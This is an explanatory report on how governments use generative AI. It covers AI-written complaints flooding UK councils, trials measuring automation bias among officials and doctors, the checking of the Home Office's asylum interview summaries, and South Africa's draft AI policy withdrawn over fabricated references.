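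In November 2026, The Guardian reported on AI-written emails clogging the inboxes of UK councils and MPs. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a short digest of that article, reports that local government lawyers say complaints that used to run to two pages are now often ten times longer, and some reach 200 pages. A caseworker for a Labour MP estimated that about half of the emails the office receives involve AI. A fuller summary, Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), quotes the same caseworker as saying that this has made correspondence harder to process. It adds that researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the research organisation GovAI have named the swamping of government bodies with AI-written requests "agentic flooding".

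This evidence is weaker than the trials. Officials are guessing which letters involve AI, and those who complain to a newspaper about their inboxes may have the worst ones. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests last year, but that number doesn't show how many a chatbot wrote, or whether AI caused the increase.

Still, a few long letters could cancel the savings in the trials. If an official reads a page in two minutes, a two-page complaint takes four minutes, a 20-page one takes 40, and a 200-page one takes most of a working day. Receiving one 20-page complaint a day instead of a two-page one would add 36 minutes of reading, more than the 26 minutes that users in the cross-government trial reported saving.

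A survey about time saved would miss this extra work because it measures how much faster people work with Copilot, not how much more work they receive. A comparison of users and non-users would also miss it, since both groups receive the longer letters.

An official who replies to a letter written by a chatbot has to check its claims as well as read it, because it can contain the same errors as an official's AI draft. The sender may never have checked those claims, and the official can't return the letter to the model for correction. A long letter may also make the main complaint hard to find, a concern Thomas reports from Newport.

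The extra letters also do some good, because chatbots help people who cannot pay for advice or who find formal writing difficult, as the title of TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* suggests. If the council stops the 84-year-old woman's night visits because a summary left out her fall, her daughter might use a chatbot to challenge the decision, and she would be right to. A council that discouraged AI-written complaints could lose one of its last chances to find its own mistakes.

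The council could have its own AI assistant summarise the daughter's 20 pages. The official would then have to check that the summary mentions the fall, which may appear only once, in the middle of a long passage about the law.

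## What controlled experiments show

In the Copilot trials, keener staff may have been more likely to get the tool, so it is hard to tell how much Copilot itself contributed. A randomised experiment with enough participants avoids this because the two groups start out much alike, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the tool. Researchers can also put known errors into AI answers and measure how often reviewers accept them.

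### A randomised trial in a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland tested 143 of its staff, about 7% of the workforce. They preregistered the trial, putting their plan on record in advance. Participants chose either a document task or a data task. Everyone did a short test without AI, and then the researchers randomly gave some of them a web application built on GPT-4o.

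In the documents task, 76 people had up to an hour to answer 12 questions about an insurer's report on its finances and management. Two experts scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing who had used AI. In the data task, 67 people had to supply 40 figures about an insurer. Those without AI worked in a spreadsheet.

| Task | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Average score out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 |
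| Documents | Minutes taken | 33 | 50 |
| Data | Correct figures out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Data | Minutes taken | 33.5 | 32.5 |

AI users scored 17% higher on document tasks and took about a third less time, but on data tasks they got 12% fewer figures right and saved no time.

People who had done badly on the first documents test gained most. The bottom half's average score rose from 1.38 to 2.12 with AI. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because people who score low through bad luck tend to do better next time. The top half's scores fell on the second test, which was slightly harder, but they fell less with AI (from 2.67 to 2.28) than without it (from 2.72 to 2.05).

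The gain in quality is less certain than the gain in speed. Two of the 12 questions could be read as yes-or-no questions, and between a quarter and a third of the people without AI answered them that way, which earned at most one point. The application wrote fuller answers, so its users scored higher on those questions even if the others had understood the report just as well. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the participants, the AI users' advantage shrank from 0.32 points to 0.23.

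AI also helped with some questions but not others. When the answer was in one part of the report, such as the duties of the board, AI users scored 2.56 and the others 1.14. When participants had to draw on the whole report to describe the insurer's business, AI users did worse, scoring 1.1 against 1.93. A care assessment is more like the second question, because the importance of the fall on page 61 depends mainly on what the rest of the file says about the woman's nights.

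The data task attracted people who already worked with data, so the AI could help them less. Some participants also left the word "ratio" out of a question about a capital ratio and got the wrong answer. Checking such an answer against the source may not reveal the mistake, because the figure can be correct for the question the person typed.

The 33 minutes include at least some checking. Participants said they tended to compare the AI's answers with their own reading of the document, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues think that people who were only trying to finish would have been even faster. But a third of the AI users who answered a later survey had submitted the AI's responses without changing them. Participants timed themselves, and about a quarter dropped out of each task.

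Leigh and Wong (2024) planned a smaller trial with Australian public servants, registered as number 14140 with the American Economic Association. Each of 10 to 20 participants would do four fictional policy tasks, two with generative AI and two without, in up to 30 minutes each. Senior public servants independent of the study would grade the answers. Having each person work both with and without AI removes much of the effect of individual skill, which matters in such a small group. The trial was due to end in October 2024, but its registry entry lists no results.

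### Following a machine, or following a hunch

Average scores can improve even when people accept wrong answers in some cases. Automation bias takes two forms: acting on wrong advice, and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

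Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments on algorithmic advice before most officials used chatbots. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed that a human expert had. In the first experiment, ordinary citizens did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people may still follow both kinds of advice too readily.

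The second experiment, again with citizens, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already expect.

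Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their third experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as memory of the scandal does. Civil servants may also be more careful than the public, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

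Expectations can also affect trust when no ethnic stereotype is involved. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports that frontline officials trust AI recommendations "if they confirm their professional judgment". Even a caseworker who is quite sceptical of AI in general may therefore fail to question a summary that leaves out the 84-year-old woman's fall, if they already believe she is coping well.

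### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The closest test to government casework is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people with benefits but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked without AI, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and varied how many of the 45 were wrong, from none to 21.

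Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and about 70% with suggestions. To measure the harm from incorrect suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions for which at least some participants had seen one. On these, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 19% with an incorrect one. Random guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time.

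Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Caseworkers got about three-quarters of these right unaided, and a wrong suggestion cut that by roughly two-thirds. A correct suggestion raised it by only about ten points, because there was little left to gain. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right more than about 80% of the time to help with easy questions. Across all 35 questions, the threshold is only about a third. The 80% estimate rests on just four questions, but it suggests that an office gains most from a chatbot on unfamiliar questions and can easily do worse with one on questions its staff already know.

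A real chatbot built for these caseworkers would have scored between 76% and 82% on the experiment's question sets. It presumably makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so it might still help with those. An office would have to test whether it does, because its staff are unlikely to notice.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Caseworkers reported following the chatbot's suggestions about 70% of the time, and this rate did not depend significantly on the chatbot's quality. They therefore rejected many correct answers. Even with a chatbot that made no mistakes, they answered only 65% of hard questions correctly.

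The experiment tested only how well caseworkers could check suggestions against what they already knew, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools. Such checks achieved little when caseworkers were unsure of the rules, but this doesn't mean that they can't check suggestions using other sources. At work, they could open the policy manual, though that would take longer than they spent on each question in the experiment, a median of 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one.

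### What doctors catch

Most other recent experiments with AI errors involve doctors, who, like caseworkers, have professional training, little time and personal responsibility for the result. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so a much shorter course for officials is unlikely to be enough. The trial had no group without AI, though, so it can't show whether flawed advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone.

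Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined having the AI cite its sources, a remedy many offices favour. They asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The errors were the model's own, which makes them more realistic than planted ones.

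The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When a doctor had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Having to commit to an answer first may have helped by giving the doctors something to compare the AI's answer with.

The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the doctors' opinions of the citations at random, so a doctor who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, a reference can make a false statement more convincing, so an official who sees "page 61" beside a sentence should open the page and check whether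 it supports the sentence.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. If the same holds for text, junior office staff, who often check drafts, would be the most likely to let errors through.

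Reviewers check AI drafts better when they know the events described. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. One invention is too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. The omissions were probably less serious, because 58% of the notes that the doctors wrote without AI left out the same items.

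*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a much larger improvement from human review, which cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition makes different mistakes from a language model. It often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than a plausible wrong date. In one simulation with AI-written notes, doctors took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

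These results fit the earlier test, in which 20 doctors sent more than a third of the faulty patient messages unedited. Across all these experiments, people caught or resisted between about a fifth and over 90% of errors, depending on the error, the reviewer and what the reviewer could compare the output with, so an office can't apply any one of these figures to its own summaries.

### Green's case against relying on a human check

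If trained people so often follow wrong advice, a rule that requires a person to check may protect the public less than intended. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world and argued that people can't do the task these policies give them. He wrote mainly about software that predicts, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime, but many of the same rules now apply to generative AI.

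Green objects to each of the usual ways of writing a rule requiring human oversight. An office can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving officials discretion to overrule the software doesn't help if they use that discretion badly. Judges in several parts of the US often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Stricter policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that reviewers understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

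He then argues that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency can advertise the software as more accurate than its staff, then answer any criticism by pointing to the staff who review it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, while describing it to critics as a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the official who approved the result gets the blame, despite having had no say in buying or designing the system.

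In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and must itself be reliable if it does. A council that justifies AI summaries in this way has the same problem. If the caseworker reads the whole file anyway, the summary saves little time, and if not, the council depends on the summary being right.

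### When a check can work

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which limits how far it applies to AI text. A caseworker who doubts a summary can usually find the answer in the file, but a judge who doubts a risk score can't look up what the defendant will do next year. The objection is therefore stronger for policy advice, where no document contains the right answer, than for facts such as a date or a dose.

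Green himself cites a case in which human checking worked reasonably well. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a tool to screen reports of child neglect overrode many of its errors. Critics of his view can also point out that the worst results come from people who had no source to consult. They can argue that oversight works when reviewers have enough time, the original sources and real authority to overrule the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight first as a matter of organisational design and only then of screen design.

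The reply is plausible, but none of these conditions is enough by itself. The American judges often used their authority badly, and the dermatologists misread some of their sources. More time may not prevent mistakes either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments. They did so about as often with time pressure as without, although the mistakes were larger under pressure. The experiments described here don't show how much all three conditions would help together, because none compared reviewers who had all three with reviewers who had none.

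Telling reviewers what to look for may help too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts reviewed AI answers. Without a list of error types, only one to three of them mentioned any particular type of hallucination. One expert caught an invented citation detail by chance, because it involved the expert's own name. When they worked from a list, specific hallucinations were among the errors they identified most often. The sample is small, but the result supports requiring officials to check every date and figure rather than to "review" the text.

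A good reviewer also can't correct a text they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. An office that forwards only the summaries its software marks as doubtful is relying on the software to detect its own errors.

Green would keep human judgement, but he wants an agency to show that a system suits the decision, and that any human check it relies on works, before the public reviews and approves the system's use. Full public approval would be a lot to ask for a tool that summarises meeting notes, but the demand for evidence is reasonable and a council could meet it cheaply. It could put known errors into summaries of closed cases and ask caseworkers to check the summaries in the time they normally have.

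The test needs a fair number of errors. If caseworkers catch 14 out of 20 (70%), their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 50% to nearly 90%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 80%. The errors should include omissions, which are harder to check for.

### Consequences, fatigue and real cases

Missing an error in these experiments had no consequences for the participants or anyone else. An official whose name is on a decision has more reason to be careful. In the Los Angeles study, 37% of caseworkers failed an attention check, and some of them might have read more closely with a real client waiting. But a waiting client can also make an official hurry. The experiments included neither accountability nor a real workload, so they can't show which has the stronger effect.

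Most experiments also last only an hour or two and include many errors. Nearly a third of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, and some caseworkers saw 21 wrong suggestions out of 45. An official with a good assistant might read fifty summaries before reaching one with a serious error, and might be months into the work by then. Errors are probably harder to catch under those conditions, so detection rates in experiments may be higher than those in practice.

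Officials can also come to rely on a tool less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's finding that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old practice. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the Los Angeles caseworkers' chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. Officials who lose interest in a tool avoid being misled by it but also give up any time it could save them.

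Participants in experiments have usually never met the person in the file, who is often fictional. In the story that Lyu and colleagues heard, the social worker who caught a badly wrong Copilot summary was dealing with a real assessment and care plan. Someone who has visited the 84-year-old woman may remember the fall without opening the file, and would catch an omission that most participants would miss. A caseworker covering for a sick colleague has no such memory and is in much the same position as the participants.

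## Asylum case summaries in the UK: from pilot to national use

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has given caseworkers across the country AI summaries of asylum interviews since April 2026. Its records show that specialists checked every summary during the pilot but check very few in national use. Unlike the experiments, these records concern real claims and deadlines. But they cover only what the ministry decided to count, and it has published no figures on how often caseworkers read the full transcript once they have a summary. Much of the evidence from 2026 is public only because the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended, asked for it.

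### What the two tools do

People who claim asylum explain at an interview what they fear in their home country. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it into a short document that helps a caseworker get to know the case, or return to it after a break.

The Asylum Policy Search tool works like a chatbot. A caseworker asks about conditions in a country, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant parts of the Home Office's country notes, which provide the policy basis for decisions. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, released in 2024. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model.

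Neither tool decides a claim. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told MPs in written answers titled *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. They must also open the full country note rather than rely on the tool's summary. These rules require a caseworker with both tools to read everything that a caseworker without them would read.

### The 2024 pilots

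The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of each tool. Both pilots compared caseworkers who had the tool with colleagues who did not, and both groups logged details of each case.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
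| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Of the 37 minutes saved on policy research, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision.

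Caseworkers recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability. It gives no margin of error for either time saving. The summaries were tested with only 15 people in each comparison group, so a few slow readers could account for part of the 23-minute saving.

Only 26 people answered the user survey. Ministers and critics both cite its finding that 23% of users, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The designers left page references out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

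Users of policy search reported that it supplied enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but only 54% of the 39 survey respondents said they would keep using it. Some saw no advantage over searching the country notes directly.

### The specialists' unpaid minutes

In the pilot, technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before caseworkers saw it. They removed 9% of them for inaccuracies or missing information, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way.

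The Home Office did not count the specialists' time when it calculated the 23-minute saving. The saving is the difference between the times logged by two groups of caseworkers, and the evaluation does not report how long the specialists took. The Home Office also did not work out whether the tools were good value for money, because it said it needed a larger sample and the costs of full deployment to do so.

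As a rough estimate, if specialists checked 100 summaries, 91 would reach caseworkers and save them about 35 hours, at 23 minutes each. Checking would use more staff time than the summaries saved if it took more than 21 minutes per summary. A specialist has to know what is in the transcript to notice missing information, and caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes to review one. Specialists could be a good deal faster because they don't have to weigh the claim, but 21 minutes is little time to read 50 pages.

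The specialists' review also limits what the pilot can show about the quality of decisions. The Home Office had assessors review a sample of decisions from both groups. Similar shares met its standard, and the assessors traced none of the faults to the tool. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. These findings are mildly reassuring about summaries that have passed a check, but they don't show what happens when a bad summary reaches a busy caseworker, because the specialists had removed the bad ones they found. Caseworkers may also be poor judges of whether a summary influenced them, since the benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one.

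### What replaced the check

All asylum caseworkers got policy search in July 2025 and the summaries on 27 April 2026. A week before the summaries were released, an MP asked about error rates, and Norris cited the pilot's 9% figure and the specialists' review of every summary. Another MP then asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers in general use. Norris pointed to the duty to read all the evidence and to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, which cover whether the caseworker considered every document. He also said that caseworkers could report problems with policy search to an inbox, and that the Home Office was setting out a similar approach for summaries. He did not mention any check on summaries before caseworkers used them.

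In effect, the caseworker took over the specialists' job. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for the Open Rights Group and the university SOAS, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because caseworkers have to read the transcript but nobody has told them to compare the summary with it. Someone who reads the whole transcript carefully will probably notice if the summary contradicts it, but may well not notice if the summary leaves something out, such as a second arrest described on page 38.

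The routine quality checks don't fill this gap. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the only mandatory check is on whether caseworkers read the evidence, and that it doesn't cover the summary. The inbox received seven reports in four months.

Policy search is checked even less. In April, specialists and the team that writes the country notes were still testing it. By August this testing had stopped, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report by EIN, an immigration law network. Country notes change when conditions in a country change, so earlier tests can't show how well the tool handles notes published later.

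### The live sample

Specialists continued to check some summaries after the rollout, reviewing 203 between April and July. Illingworth, citing the Home Office's reply to a freedom of information request, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. EIN gives the same total and failure rate, citing the Open Rights Group's full report. Neither account explains what happened to the remaining 19 summaries.

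Summaries that fail the first review, or that a specialist flags, get a second one. Fifty-six summaries had a second review and 30 of them failed, which the Open Rights Group counts as 15% of the sample. If all 45 of the original failures were among the 56, at least 15 of those 45 passed the second time. The specialists evidently disagree about a fair number of summaries, which is understandable given their criteria.

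| | Pilot | Live sample |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Treatment of missing facts | Enough to remove a summary | Scored under "relevance", which cannot fail a summary |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |

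The criteria behind the pilot's 9% and the two live figures are too different to support the Open Rights Group's conclusion that the error rate has gone up. An accurate summary can fail the live check because a specialist does not find it useful, which would push the live rate up. A summary that leaves out the second arrest can pass if the rest is correct and the specialist still finds it useful, which would push the rate down. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. To find out whether the tool has become worse, the Home Office could have specialists re-mark the 203 summaries by the pilot's criteria.

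The live criteria also cover omissions poorly, though these are probably the most common kind of error in AI summaries. But specialists do rate on the form whether the summary omitted the most important facts, so the Home Office has those scores and could publish them.

Chance matters less than the criteria. If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the true share that would fail a first review is probably between 17% and 28%, and the share that would fail both reviews is probably between 11% and 20%. For the pilot's 9%, the range is roughly 6% to 12% if the pilot produced about 370 summaries, as the number of logged cases suggests. The gap between that 9% and the 22% that failed a first review is therefore too large to be chance, while the gap between 9% and the 15% that failed both is borderline. These ranges would be wrong if the specialists had picked doubtful-looking or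 easy summaries, and neither account describes how they chose.

### Three in a thousand

The other widely quoted figure, that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, is less reliable than the failure rate. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The 0.3% comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by an estimated 70,000 cases, which Illingworth reconstructs as four months at an average of 17,515 cases a month. But the tool became operational on 27 April, so the period was little more than three months, and not every case the Home Office handles in a month will have produced a new summary. If there were only 20,000 summaries, specialists checked 1%.

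The percentage of summaries checked has little effect on how precisely the failure rate can be estimated. A random sample of 203 is about as precise for 70,000 summaries as for 20,000. But the percentage matters for the people whose claims the summaries describe. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were faulty, the specialists would have come across about 30 of the 3,000 faulty ones, and caseworkers would have had to notice the other 2,970 or so.

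The inbox received only seven reports, but that number is a poor measure of how many errors caseworkers caught. Some may have spotted a fault, relied on the transcript instead and seen no reason to send an email. The Home Office therefore can't use the inbox to find out how well the tool is working.

### "They cannot be used in isolation"

The Home Office has defended the tools in much the same way throughout. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement to the magazine *WIRED* that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, and that the department regularly monitors performance. Norris told MPs that everyone in the department had to complete a learning package called "AI for all" in 2025, and that caseworkers had comprehensive training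 on policy search before it went live. He conceded that policy search had no standard operating procedure. A general course is a reasonable start, but it is unlikely to teach caseworkers what an interview summary tends to leave out.

The critics' first complaint is that claimants don't know about any of this. "No process and/or tooling details are currently released to asylum claimants," Norris wrote, adding that the use of AI had not changed this. A claimant can correct the interview record but never sees the summary.

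Claimants aren't shown their summaries, which rules out what may be the easiest check. A specialist has to read 50 pages to discover that a summary omits a second arrest, whereas the claimant would notice at once. Showing claimants their summaries would add work and expense, since many would need a translation and some would dispute the wording of what is only a working document. For now, they have to wait for the decision. They can point out a wrong date in a refusal letter on appeal, but if the letter doesn't mention the second arrest, they can't tell whether the caseworker disbelieved it or never read about it.

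Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (March 2026), written by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, concludes that the Home Office's use of the tools is probably unlawful. According to EIN's summary, it may breach procedural fairness, data protection and equality law. One concern is that claimants have no opportunity to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

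The opinion is not a court ruling, and the Open Rights Group commissioned it partly to explain how campaigners can challenge government AI, in court if necessary. Still, its point about correction is hard for the Home Office to answer. The ministry usually says that a person makes the decision. That is a good reply to the charge of automated decision-making, which depends on how far a human is involved, but it doesn't address the concern that the ministry may hold an inaccurate account of someone's life that they can't see.

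The barristers also criticise the Home Office for not following the government's own AI Playbook, which dates from February 2025. According to Alsherif and Deen, the ministry has confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots came before the Playbook, but the full rollout of both tools came after it.

The summary pilot was too small to test properly whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants. The Home Office carried out equality assessments before the pilots. In April 2026 a second minister, Tapp, said in *Asylum* (2026) that the department was updating them and intended to publish them once the summary tool was fully in use. Illingworth found in October that the department had not yet done so.

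The AI summaries may face outside scrutiny. Bot Mutiny reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it is considering. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations of its own.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

The Home Office says that the summaries save 23 minutes per case and that caseworkers still read everything. Illingworth argues that these claims are in tension, because the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review.

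Suppose a summary takes five minutes to read and the whole transcript takes the usual 72. A caseworker who trusts the summary and spends another 15 minutes looking up a few passages finishes in 20 minutes, saving 52. A caseworker who reads both in full takes 77 minutes, five more than without the summary. If caseworkers looked up only a few passages in about half of all cases and read the whole transcript in the rest, the average saving would be 23 minutes.

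A more favourable explanation is that caseworkers still read the full transcript and the summary helps them work faster. Users in the pilot said it refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was based on. Someone who knows that a claim is based on political activity may read the pages about schooling faster without skipping them. A caseworker who has already read the transcript can also use the summary when they return to the case weeks later, which is probably its safest use. If everybody read the full transcript in 44 minutes instead of 72, the average saving would also be 23 minutes.

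Illingworth's argument is slightly too strong, but the pilot's average can't show which explanation is right. The Home Office could find out by recording, for a sample of cases, whether the caseworker opened the transcript and how long they kept it open.

Individual caseworkers have a clear incentive to skip rereading the transcript. It takes most of an hour and usually turns up nothing, because most summaries pass the specialists' check.

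Caseworkers face this choice under pressure. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) covers the second half of 2025, before the summaries came into general use. Of the caseworkers surveyed, 84% believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. In the year to May 2025, staff left at a rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. Many of the people now reading AI summaries are therefore new to the work, and in the experiment with radiologists, the least experienced were the most easily misled.

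Tuckett's findings also weaken the Home Office's argument that its existing quality checks will catch problems. Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the work of the specialists who assess decisions, but in some units they were not doing so. Where they did, they found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory.

The same poor record can be used to argue for the tool. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 contained "significant or fail errors". Caseworkers were evidently missing things without AI, and a summary of a claim's main points might well help new recruits. However, the pilot found no such improvement. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* suggests one reason to doubt that AI summaries would improve decisions, which is that writing a summary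 helps officers order their thinking. A caseworker who receives a finished summary loses that benefit, even if the summary is accurate.

Any time the tools save has not yet led to faster decisions. The Open Rights Group's analysis, as EIN reports it, found that after April 2026 the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures don't show that AI slowed decisions down. The number of claims waiting for a decision had fallen from nearly 98,000 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 by November 2025, so there were fewer to decide, and high staff turnover could have lengthened the wait.

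## Official documents published with AI errors

Published documents are easier to check than asylum summaries, which nobody outside the Home Office can compare with the original interviews. Any reader can look up a footnote, and readers have caught several governments citing books, articles and events that don't exist. South Africa's draft policy on AI prompted Bhattacharya (2026) to collect examples in *Five Times AI Hallucinations Embarrassed Governments*, for the news site Rest of World. According to Scroll, which republished the list, the draft was the first document a government had withdrawn over AI hallucinations.

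### South Africa's AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved its draft AI policy at meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the communications department published the 86-page document for comment on 10 April. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that at least six of its 67 references were fictitious. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. In a statement quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the "most plausible explanation" was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

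Two officials later acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used to edit the document, which nobody had disclosed during drafting. The department's director-general traced the references to a document from Chile that staff had translated from Spanish and used as background, but she did not confirm that the fictitious ones came from it. The investigation was still open in May. ChatGPT may have invented the fictitious references, or staff may have copied them from an already faulty document. In either case, a reviewer who looked them up would have found the problem.

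Nobody seems to have been responsible for checking the references. Malatsi told members of parliament that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reports. A cabinet can't be expected to check footnotes, so the department should have checked them before the draft reached cabinet.

Looking up all 67 references, at five minutes each, would have taken less than six hours. A partial check would probably have been enough. If six were fake, a reviewer who looked up 20 at random had about a 90% chance of finding at least one, which would have been reason to look up the rest. Instead, the department had to start again, with seven unpaid outside experts reviewing the evidence and references. It first aimed to publish a new draft in January 2027. By September, the date had slipped to March, according to Whitehead (2026) in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

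The department suspended two officials as a precaution, without a finding of guilt. Some members of parliament worried that the department was using them as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight. Malatsi accepted that the department had "a systems challenge" as well as a problem with people.

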